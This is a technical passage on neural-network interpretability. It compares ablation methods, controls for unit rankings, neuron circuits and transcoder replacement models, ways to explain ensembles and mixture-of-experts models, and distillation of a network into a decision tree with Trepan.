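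Mean and swapped-input ablation can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours swapped inputs because each inserted set of activations has occurred naturally in the network, while an average may never occur. Suppose a unit's activation *y* is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, and the next layer computes max(*y* − 1, 0). Mean ablation sets *y* to 1, so the output is 0. Swapping gives an output of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5.

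In language models, zero ablation is usually the most damaging of the three. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a sub-model needed more components to perform well when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their mean. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. One plausible reason is that units in such classifiers are often at zero anyway.

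Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two causes of the damage. Deletion is the loss of the unit's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value passes false information to later layers, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. For example, spoofing occurs when an applicant has £20,000 of debt but unit *A* is given the value it would have for someone with £40,000.

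Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes the same information. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least damage, and attribute any damage beyond that to spoofing. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero, 18 per cent as much as a swapped input and 33 per cent as much as the mean, so most of the damage from these three methods was spoofing.

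Li and Janson also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation with its importance scores was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and swapped-input ablation, and 0.91 for the best constant. Finding that constant takes a small training run for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts behind a behaviour, allows up to 1,000 training steps. The mean is a reasonable compromise for ranking many units, but anyone who reports a large effect from zeroing a unit in a language model should repeat the test with another value.

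### Controls for the shock of removal

Removing many units can push a network into states that never occurred in training. If the output then collapses, the cause may be the general disruption rather than the importance of those particular units. A developer can check by removing the same number of units at random. If that does equal damage, the test gives no evidence that the ranked units matter more than others.

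A stricter control uses random units from the same layers as the ranked units, with the same number from each layer. Some layers tolerate removal much better than others, so a ranking may beat random units just because of which layers its units are in. Only this control shows whether the ranking also identifies the right units within those layers.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used both controls to audit several ranking methods. The units they ranked were rows of the network's weight tables. Each row computes one output number of a layer, so zeroing the row fixes that number at zero. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows. For each method, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30 per cent of rows with the lowest importance scores and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 10 is the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens.

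They also tested whether each ranking was stable, by computing it first from 8 text samples and then from 128. The middle column gives the rank correlation between the two versions:

| Rows removed (30%) | Stability of ranking | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6 |
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Lowest by layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Lowest by mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
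| Random | – | 762,286 |
| Random, same layers as integrated gradients | – | 1,301 |
| Random, same layers as relevance propagation | – | 459 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, yet removing the rows it ranked lowest broke the model. For comparison, a model that guessed evenly among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Stability is easy to measure, but it shows only that a method gives consistent rankings. The 8 samples were also among the 128, which makes agreement more likely.

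Integrated gradients passed the layer-matched control, at 98 against 1,301 for the control, so its choice of individual rows mattered. Relevance propagation failed, because removing random rows from the same layers did less damage than removing the rows it had picked. Its advantage over plain random removal must therefore come from choosing suitable layers. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with a combined ranking that reached 66, and this comparison does not make relevance propagation's failure clear.

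They argue that their design also removes the effect of general shock, because they subtract the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows from the perplexity after removing the same number of highest-ranked rows. This works only if the shock adds the same amount to both perplexities, and a network's response to damage is rarely that regular. Ranking by mean activation gives a difference of about 791,000 even though the rows it ranked lowest were not dispensable, so the two perplexities are more informative separately.

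Which ranking does better also depends on how many rows are removed. On Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the lowest 10 per cent of rows by mean activation left perplexity at 19.0, while using integrated gradients raised it to 57. At 20 per cent, the mean-activation ranking destroyed this model as well, while perplexity with integrated gradients was 71. Removing 30 per cent does serious damage even with the better rankings. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, integrated gradients reduced average accuracy on eight standard tests from 0.67 to 0.38, not far above the score of about 0.3 for a ruined model.

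### Class sub-models in an image network

Leino and colleagues ran an early version of the keep-only test in 2018, on a layer of VGG16 with 4,096 units. For each class, they averaged the units' internal influence over photographs of that class. They kept some of the units with the largest positive influence and some with the largest negative influence, and set the rest to zero. The remaining sub-model answers "yes" when the class gets the highest score and "no" otherwise. Recall is the share of the class's photographs to which a model answers "yes":

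| Class | Original network | Sub-model by influence | Sub-model by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of the models produced a false positive. The best sub-models used less than a quarter of the layer, and some needed as few as 1 per cent of the units, or about 41, to match the original model's performance on a class. When Leino and colleagues chose units by activation, they needed at least half the layer to match the original, and sub-models with close to 1 per cent of the units recognised nothing. They tried many sizes and reported the best recall, so the figures are somewhat optimistic, though this helped both kinds of sub-model.

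The chainsaw result is the weakest explanation of the original network, although it looks like the greatest success. The original recognised 14 of every 100 chainsaws and the sub-model 71, so they disagreed on at least 57, and the sub-model's fidelity on chainsaw photographs is at most 0.43. A sub-model that recognises most of the chainsaws VGG16 missed does not explain why VGG16 missed them. The cause probably lies in the discarded units, some of which may raise the scores of rival classes.

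The experiment shows that a small set of units is enough to recognise a class, not that the original network relies on them alone. To explain the original network, a researcher should choose the number of units that gives the highest fidelity rather than the highest recall.

### Neuron circuits in language models

A circuit is a small set of connected units that accounts for one behaviour of a model. Researchers long doubted that single neurons in a language model could form compact circuits, so they trained sparse autoencoders to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then reconstructs the original activations from that list, with some error.

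Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts followed four patterns, from "The parents" to harder cases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". For each pattern, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the ranking on 40 others. The output quantity was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They kept the top-ranked neurons, set the rest to their mean activation, and repeated the test with different numbers of neurons kept.

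With RelP as the ranking method, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size. Neuron circuits had previously been larger, partly because most comparisons used the outputs of an MLP layer, which are mixtures of its neurons' activations. Switching to the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than autoencoder feature circuits, and RelP removed most of that difference.

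Neuron circuits have the advantage of using the original network's own units. An autoencoder's reconstruction error contains information that none of its features express, and in this comparison an autoencoder circuit could include that error as an extra part. But mean ablation preserved whatever the prompts had in common, so the 200 neurons mainly cover what distinguishes singular from plural, not everything the model needs to produce a verb. The circuit is also much less compact when connections are counted. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

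### Replacement models

Another approach builds a surrogate for the network's internals and traces influence through it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP layers. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from themselves. The transcoder's features are mostly inactive and usually easier to interpret than neurons.
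Replacing the language model's MLP layers with the transcoder produces what is called a replacement model.

The replacement model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues limited the set to prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easy cases.

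To explain a single prompt, the local replacement model adds back what the transcoder misses as an error term. If an MLP outputs 2.0 and the transcoder gives 1.7, the model adds a fixed 0.3 to match the MLP exactly. It also freezes the attention weights and rescaling divisors, much as RelP does. Influence between features can then be computed by multiplying and adding, and a program can draw a graph of which features fed which.

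Exact agreement on one prompt is therefore guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. If a change to an earlier layer moves the real MLP output from 2.0 to 2.4 and the transcoder's from 1.7 to 1.8, the replacement gives 2.1 instead of 2.4. Ameisen and colleagues test for such differences by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The results mostly agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. The size of the error terms also matters because they have no inputs in the graph, so influence that passes through them can't be traced further back.

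Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to image generators in *DifFRACT*, using one transcoder for each layer they studied in the image and text parts of FLUX.1. Each graph explains one feature at one place and one generation step, not the whole picture. They formed hypotheses by browsing about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, which gives many chances to find false patterns. To guard against this, they scaled the features up or down during generation and, in ten experiments, had people label the resulting images without telling them which came from an altered run.

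### Giving a unit a meaning

Interpreting a unit in an image network usually starts with its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. Leino and colleagues measured each pixel's influence on a chosen unit and rescaled the photograph to make the most influential pixels stand out, which produced the pictures of wheels and car roofs. Another method is to search a large dataset for the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and look for what they share.

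Hundreds of thousands of neurons are too many to describe by hand. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used descriptions from a 2024 project by Choi and colleagues, in which language models wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron. Another model, the simulator, received a description and some text and predicted how active the neuron would be on that text. Choi and colleagues kept the description whose predictions were closest to the neuron's real activations.

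The best of 20 descriptions may have scored well partly by luck, so it needs another test on text that wasn't used to select it. A person or a simulator uses the description to predict the unit's activation on each new passage, then compares the predictions with the true values. The new passages should include some on which the description implies that the unit is inactive. Suppose a unit's strongest examples all mention Texas. The description "Texas" is too narrow if the unit is just as active on mentions of Oklahoma and Louisiana, and "American places" is too broad if the unit is inactive on mentions of Boston.

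Often no short description of a unit passes, because the unit responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues give superposition as one likely reason. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. For example, a network with two units for three concepts could encode "wheel" as activations of (1, 0), "roof" as (0, 1) and "window" as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is then active for both wheels and windows, so its activation alone cannot show which is present. Later layers can distinguish them by using both activations, unless a wheel and a roof occur together and produce (1, 1), which looks like a very strong activation for "window".

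The examples that activate a neuron most strongly tend to hide the fact that it may have several meanings. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations, so a description based on the top examples may be wrong for moderate activations, which are far more common. Even in a small circuit of 200 neurons, each neuron may have several meanings.

A good description also doesn't show that the unit affects the output in the way its name suggests. Arora and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. An earlier study had used transcoder features to trace these steps in another model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and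 sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Rescaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' names. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capital of a different state. Rescaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, so only the descriptions support its name. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

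These tests support the group names better than the names of individual neurons. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The 23 neurons were also chosen from the 257 because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 had high influence scores too, and the six groups do not explain what those neurons contribute.

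## Explaining an ensemble through its most influential members

Each member of an ensemble is a complete model, so a developer can run it alone and compare its answer with the ensemble's. People often explain a prediction by showing only the members with the largest weights. This can mislead, because a weight determines how much a member's output counts but doesn't indicate what that output is.

### Weight and contribution

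Suppose the lender now combines three models with fixed weights and refuses a loan when the combined score is above zero. The last two columns show what happens when the lender drops one member and leaves the other weights as they are:

| Member | Weight | Score | Contribution | Combined score without it | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | refuse |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 | 0.46 | refuse |
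| 3 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 | −0.24 | approve |
| **All three** | **1.0** | | **0.16** | | **refuse (nothing removed)** |

The outcome depends on member 3, even though it has the smallest weight. Member 1 has six times that weight, but the lender would still refuse the loan without it.

Member 3 can have this effect because its scores have no upper limit. If every member gave a probability of default between 0 and 1, and the lender refused above 0.5, a member with a weight of 0.1 could push the combined probability at most 0.05 past the threshold, and a member with a weight of 0.6 at most 0.3. Weights are a better guide when all members share a bounded scale, but even then they don't show which way a member pushed.

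An ensemble member's contribution, like the conductance of a hidden unit, needs a baseline. If member 3 gave 4.0 to every applicant, it would add 0.40 to every score, and it could not explain why the lender refused this applicant and approved another. Subtracting each member's average output, or comparing two applicants, removes these constant contributions.

After dropping a member, the lender can also rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. With $F$ for the combined output, $w_j$ for the dropped member's weight and $f_j$ for its output, the new result and the change are:

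$$F_{-j} = \frac{F - w_j f_j}{1 - w_j}, \qquad F - F_{-j} = \frac{w_j\,(f_j - F)}{1 - w_j}$$

Without rescaling, removing a member changes the output by that member's contribution. With rescaling, the change depends on how far the member's output was from the combined output, so removing a member that agreed exactly with the ensemble has no effect, however large its contribution. For the applicant above, rescaling changes the score from −0.24 to −0.27 but leaves the decision the same. Rescaling never changes the decision when the threshold is zero, because it only divides the score by a positive number.

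With any other threshold, the choice can change the decision. Suppose three equally weighted members estimate the chance of default as 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.53, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 refuses the loan. Dropping the third member without rescaling lowers the result to 0.43, so the lender approves the loan, even though the dropped member was the only one below the threshold. With rescaling, the result is 0.65 and the lender refuses, which is the sensible outcome for an average of probabilities. Anyone who reports the effect of removing a member should state whether they rescaled.

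### Voting power

Members' contributions are enough to measure their influence when the ensemble adds up its members' outputs with fixed weights and the combined score is what needs explaining. Each member then adds the same amount whichever others are present, so its contribution is also its Shapley value. The same holds for a mixture of experts on a single input, since the input fixes the routing weights. This fails if the weights are rescaled for each subset of members or if the ensemble takes a vote.

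Suppose an ensemble has three members with 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51. No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the third member has as much power as each of the others despite holding only 2 per cent of the votes. The Shapley value also gives each member an equal share of one third, because the second member to join always completes the majority, and each member is second in two of the six possible orders.

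These thirds describe the voting rule before anyone knows how the members will vote. To explain one decision, the calculation should count only the votes that the members actually cast for it:

| Votes for refusal | Shapley values of members 1, 2 and 3 | Removals that end the majority of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | ½, ½, 0 | member 1 or member 2 |
| Members 1 and 3 | ½, 0, ½ | member 1 or member 3 |
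| All three | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | none |

When all three members vote for refusal, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, as with duplicate hidden units. Explaining a vote may therefore require both the Shapley values and the effect of removing each member on its own.

How the remaining votes are treated also matters. If members 1 and 2 vote for refusal and the lender drops member 1, 49 votes for refusal remain out of 51. That is fewer than the original 51 but a large majority of the votes left.

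Exact Shapley values take much less computation for ensemble members than for hidden units. Twenty members form about a million subsets, but a program can run each member once and then recount the stored votes for each subset, whereas every new set of hidden units requires another run of the network. A forest of several hundred trees has too many subsets to list, but a program can compute Shapley values for a vote without listing them. If each tree has one vote, the trees that voted for the winning decision share the credit equally. If the votes have unequal weights, the program can count how many subsets add up to each total.

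### Contributions in a reward model

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is, and developers use its scores to train language models on human preferences. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) built one as a mixture of experts. They kept an existing language model fixed and trained 20 experts on top of it, each a linear formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a score. A router weights the experts based only on the prompt, so both responses in a pair get the same routing weights.

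For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. With $\pi_k$ for the routing weight of expert *k* and $r_k$ for its score, the contribution contrast is:

$$\Delta c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big[\,r_k(x, y_w) - r_k(x, y_l)\,\big]$$

The 20 contrasts add up to the difference between the two total rewards, so together they fully explain which response the model scores higher.

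To describe an expert, Wang and colleagues took the ten pairs with the largest absolute contrast and had a language model summarise what they had in common. Examples with high routing weights mostly produced descriptions of questions, such as requests for baking advice. Selecting examples by contrast also produced descriptions of the answers that an expert scored highly, such as cooking advice that cites authoritative sources.

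The main comparison applied three ways of choosing examples to the same model, trained on pairs of Reddit replies. Agreement is the share of chosen pairs on which the expert and the full model favour the same response. The next column gives the share on which removing the expert reverses the model's decision, and the last gives the expert's own accuracy in predicting what people preferred. All figures average over the top 1 to 10 per cent of pairs for each expert:

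| Examples chosen by | Agreement with model | Decision reversed by removal | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Difference in expert's scores | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

Choosing by contribution raises agreement by more than 15 percentage points but hardly changes the effect of removal. Part of the gain in agreement is automatic, because a large contrast pushes the total in its own direction. Removing an expert reverses the decision only if the other 19 experts together favour the opposite response and the removed expert's contrast outweighs them. If an expert's contrast is 0.5 and the total is 0.8, the expert agrees with the decision, but the others supply the remaining 0.3 and would have reached the same decision without it.

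In about 92 per cent of the pairs chosen to represent an expert, removing that expert did not change the model's decision. The examples are good evidence of what the expert rewards when it contributes a lot, but poor evidence that the decisions depended on it. A developer can find decisive cases by selecting the pairs on which removing the expert reverses the decision. Wang and colleagues do not state whether they rescaled the weights after a removal, but rescaling could not change these figures because a decision depends only on the sign of the total.

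An expert can agree with the model without influencing its decision, as one of their own checks shows. They normally trained the model with three penalties, which push each decision to depend on few experts, spread the work over all of them and make their contributions differ. Without the penalties, agreement rose to 99.8 per cent and reversals fell to 0.02 per cent. All the experts had learned nearly the same formula, so each agreed with the model but no single expert had much influence on its decisions.

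The comparison in the table is also less general than it looks, because the penalties acted on contributions. When the same penalties acted on routing weights during training, examples chosen by contribution agreed with the model only 64.5 per cent of the time, and removal reversed 0.16 per cent of decisions. Much of the 93.4 per cent therefore comes from how the model was built. The effect of removal also varied erratically with the number of experts. It was 6.6, 0.06, 7.9, 0.5 and 3.1 per cent with 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 experts respectively, so the main experiment used the most favourable of the five sizes.

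Results on the second dataset, 700K, were similar, with 97.4 per cent agreement and only 1.3 per cent of decisions reversed. Three of the 20 experts trained on it received the same description, that the response follows the required output format exactly. The model predicted human preferences slightly less accurately than an earlier design that applied its penalties to routing weights, scoring 83.6 against 84.4 per cent on 700K and 68.6 against 70.4 per cent on Reddit.

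Wang and colleagues also had five people rate the examples and descriptions for five experts per method on Reddit, using scales from 1 to 5. The contribution-based versions received the highest ratings for how well the ten examples fitted together and how well the description captured them. Five experts per method is a small sample. The ratings also don't measure influence, so an expert could receive top ratings on both scales even if removing it never changed a decision.

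### What experts do in language models

In a large language model, the router in each mixture-of-experts layer activates only a few experts for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token. An expert's output is a long list of numbers that the layer adds to the model's running representation of the text. Researchers have to reduce this list to a single number before they can rank the experts by contribution.

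Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used the length of that list, treated as a vector, multiplied by the routing weight:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the routing weight and $E_i(x)$ the expert's output for the token. An expert with a high routing weight still scores low if its output is near zero. For each expert, Herbst and colleagues gave a language model the 20 passages with the highest scores, together with the words that the expert's output made more likely. The language model wrote a one-sentence label. A separate model then received ten passages where the expert was active and ten where it was not, and used the label to tell them apart.

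Most labels reached an F1 score above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in whole subjects such as biology.

They then tested 30 experts from OLMoE on new sentences that a language model had written from the labels alone. Each sentence contained a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". For most sentences, the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight of the layer's 64 experts by how much it added directly to the target word's score. It was inactive 80 per cent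 of the time on sentences written for other experts.

Both results are weaker than they sound. Only eight experts are active for a token, so any active expert that pushes towards the target word is automatically in the top eight. An average expert is inactive for 87.5 per cent of tokens (56 in 64), so 80 per cent is not unusual. The test does show that the labels predict fairly well when an expert becomes active. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they calculated each expert's direct effect on the target word without removing the expert. This calculation leaves out any effect the expert has through later layers.

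Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, dispute that one label can describe an expert. Text contains far more narrow topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them, and the paper gives two reasons why these might not belong together. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts, which can force the router to spread tokens from one subject across many experts.

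To test this, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when each expert was active and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent domain, all 20 should fall into a single group. Features picked at random would spread over about 16.6 groups. The experts' features spread over an average of 10.8 groups in the OLMoE layer they examined and 11.3 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, another open model. One expert was active for C preprocessor commands as well as for herbs and spices. The experts are clearly less coherent than a single subject, though expecting exactly one group is too strict, because a broad subject such as medicine could fill several.

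Lasy and colleagues then wrote longer descriptions from 45 features per expert. For each feature, the language model that wrote the description saw passages where the router had chosen the expert and passages where it had not, although the feature was active in both. Another model used the description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages, only 15 per cent of which were positive:

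| Basis of the description | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the largest contributions (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The same labelling method had scored above 0.8 in its original test, but the two sets of scores are not comparable. Always predicting "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive and 0.26 when 15 per cent are. The original test also drew its positive passages from those where the expert was most active, whereas the new one included the expert's ordinary activity and judged matches more strictly.

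Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Labels based on contributions describe what an expert does when it has a large effect, but Lasy and colleagues tested them on which tokens the router sends to the expert. Their evidence is better on that narrower question, and it counts against describing an expert by one task. It doesn't settle whether an expert performs a similar operation on all the unrelated topics it receives. Even their own descriptions are rough guides, because more than half of the predictions that an expert was active were wrong on gpt-oss-20b.

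### Experts that people can read

A designer can avoid some of these problems by building the mixture from readable models. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) uses linear formulas or soft decision trees, which replace each yes-or-no split with a gradual one so that gradient-based training works. The system sends each input to exactly one expert and uses that expert's output as the prediction, so an expert's weight always matches its contribution.

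The router can be a linear formula too, in which case a person can read the whole calculation, or it can be a neural network, which hides the reason for choosing an expert. A third version adds an ordinary network as one more expert for difficult cases. Ismail and colleagues compared all of these on sales forecasts for Rossmann, a chain of shops. The error is the root mean squared error, so lower is better:

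| Model | Cases handled by a readable expert | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | 100% | 1,499 |
| One soft tree | 100% | 1,181 |
| 20 linear experts, linear router | 100% | 1,299 |
| 20 soft trees, linear router | 100% | 821 |
| 20 soft trees, network router | 100% | 548 |
| Soft trees plus a network, network router | 43% | 452 |
| One ordinary network | 0% | 458 |

On these data, a mixture that a person can read in full has an error about 80 per cent higher than the network's. Letting a network do the routing reduces the gap to about 20 per cent, but then no one can see why a case went to one tree rather than another. The version that matches the network leaves more than half of the cases to a network. The size of the gap depends heavily on the data. For predicting FICO credit scores, the fully readable mixture had an error of 3.37 against 3.32 for a network, and in many time-series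 forecasts it did better than the networks.

Ismail and colleagues asked 15 participants to predict whether a sales forecast would rise, fall or stay the same after a change to the inputs. Participants were right 69 per cent of the time with the mixture's own formula, and 42 per cent with SHAP scores for an ordinary network's input features. The two explanations were for different models, so the gap may reflect a simpler model as well as a better explanation.

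Restricting every expert to the same type of model can also be wasteful, because a tree needs many splits to approximate a sloping line. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) therefore combines shallow trees, linear classifiers and quadratic discriminants, which draw curved boundaries based on how each class is spread out. The paper compares this mixture with random forests, which are ensembles of many decision trees. On six of eight real datasets, the better version of the mixture came within two percentage points of the forest's accuracy or exceeded it. It was clearly less accurate on sonar signals (73 against 80 per cent) and wine chemistry (94 against 99 per cent).

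The mixture's largest reported advantage was on census data, 85 against 79 per cent accuracy, but the 85 per cent may come from a linear classifier trained alone. Whenever one expert handled more than 90 per cent of cases on average, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained that type of model alone and reported whichever accuracy was higher. The linear classifier handled 90.2 per cent of the census cases.

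Their way of counting also brings back the problem of weights. They count a case as handled by the expert with the largest routing weight, but the prediction combines the probabilities from all the experts. Suppose a tree with a weight of 0.6 gives a 0.45 probability of default, and a linear classifier with a weight of 0.4 gives 0.90. The combined probability is 0.63, so the mixture predicts default even though the tree counted as handling the case predicts repayment.

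*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) changes where the experts in a language model put their outputs, but does not make the experts themselves readable. In a standard layer, the outputs of all active experts are added together in the same positions. In the new design, each of 768 experts supplies one number in its own position. A language model described each position from passages with high values there, and a score measured how much better the description fitted that position than others. The new design scored 0.523 and a standard mixture of experts scored 0.268. The new design predicted text less well, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.417 instead of 2.22 (a perplexity of about 11.2 instead of 9.2), although the standard model had more parameters and used 3.3 per cent more computation.

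### Why a vote among simple models can be hard to explain

An ensemble's combined decision may be hard to understand even if every member is readable. An applicant may want to know which of her answers were enough to cause the refusal, whatever she had written elsewhere on the form. Such a set of answers is called a sufficient reason. For a single tree, a program can check a proposed sufficient reason quickly by following every branch that the other answers could lead to. For a vote among many trees, it must check that no combination of the other answers could produce a majority for approval.

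Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved that no fast method can do this check for every ensemble of trees or linear models. The proof assumes that P is not equal to NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but no one has proved it. Under the same assumption, no fast method can find the smallest set of answers whose change could reverse the decision for every such ensemble. Making each member very small does not help, because the difficulty comes from combining the members.

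Reducing the number of members does help if they are trees. With *k* trees of at most *m* leaves each, an input can reach at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves. Three trees with ten leaves each give 1,000 combinations, which a program can check one by one, while a hundred such trees give $10^{100}$. For a fixed number of trees, the running time for both tasks can therefore stay manageable as the trees grow, although every extra tree increases it. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is an exception, since it is already hard for one tree.

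Both tasks are already hard for an ensemble of just two linear models. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target, and is known to be hard. One linear model can test whether a total is at least the target and another whether it is at most the target, so finding an input that passes both tests solves the problem. The proof for the smallest sufficient reason uses five linear models.

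These results cover explanations based on input features, for ensembles that take a majority or weighted vote, but the members' contributions remain easy to compute. The results also describe the worst case, so a particular forest of a hundred trees may be quick to explain, and specialised solvers can exploit this. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when feature explanations matter. This makes the computation easier, but a person may find a deep tree too long to read.

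## Distilling a network into one decision tree

An ordinary tree-learning program carries out most of the steps in distilling a network or an ensemble into one readable tree. The designer must still choose what the tree may test, which inputs to run through the network and how large the tree may grow, and these choices largely determine how good the tree is.

### The procedure

For the lender, distillation takes six steps:

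1. Choose features that a reader understands. They need not be the network's own inputs, as long as a program can compute them from those inputs. The lender's network refuses applicants whose debt exceeds a limit between 50 and 67 per cent of their income, so "debt divided by income" separates its answers much better than debt or income alone.
2. Choose the inputs. Past applications are the natural choice, but the network can also process applications with no known outcome, and invented ones.
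3. Run the network on each input and record its answer, either as a class ("default") or as a probability or raw score.
4. Grow the tree on these answers as if they were the true labels.
5. Limit the tree's size, either with a cap on its depth or number of leaves, or by pruning, which removes branches that add little.
6. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in growing the tree. If it is too low, change the features, the inputs or the size limit and start again.

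A developer can use the network to label as many training examples as they want, which removes a weakness of ordinary tree learning. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) points out that only a very small fraction of the training data reaches a node low in the tree. With 10,000 applicants and evenly balanced splits, a node below ten splits has about ten applicants, too few to choose the next split reliably. The lender cannot produce more applicants with known outcomes, but it can run the network on any number of new applications.

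### Trepan

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes Trepan, a program Craven and Shavlik built around this advantage in 1995. Trepan first runs the network on the network's training examples. It then grows the tree one node at a time, creating new inputs for each node.

Suppose the path to a node consists of "debt above £15,000" and "income below £35,000". Trepan generates applicants who meet both conditions until the node has at least 1,000 real and generated cases in total, and runs the network on them. It draws each feature's value at random and separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

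Most tree programs finish one branch before they start the next. Trepan always expands the node with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node *n*, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network at that node. A node with a reach of 0.40 and a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.02, while one with a reach of 0.10 and a fidelity of 0.70 scores 0.03. Trepan expands the second node first, although only a quarter as many applicants get there. If the user allows only a small tree, its few splits therefore go where they could correct the most disagreements.

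A split in Trepan can combine several conditions. An *m*-of-*n* split is true when at least *m* of its *n* conditions hold. For example, a 2-of-3 split could be true when an applicant meets at least two of the conditions "debt above £15,000", "income below £35,000" and "no savings". Trepan starts with the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries adding a condition, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, and continues as long as the separation improves. It doesn't use the same feature in two such splits on one path, because inventing applicants who fit the whole path could then become a hard problem.

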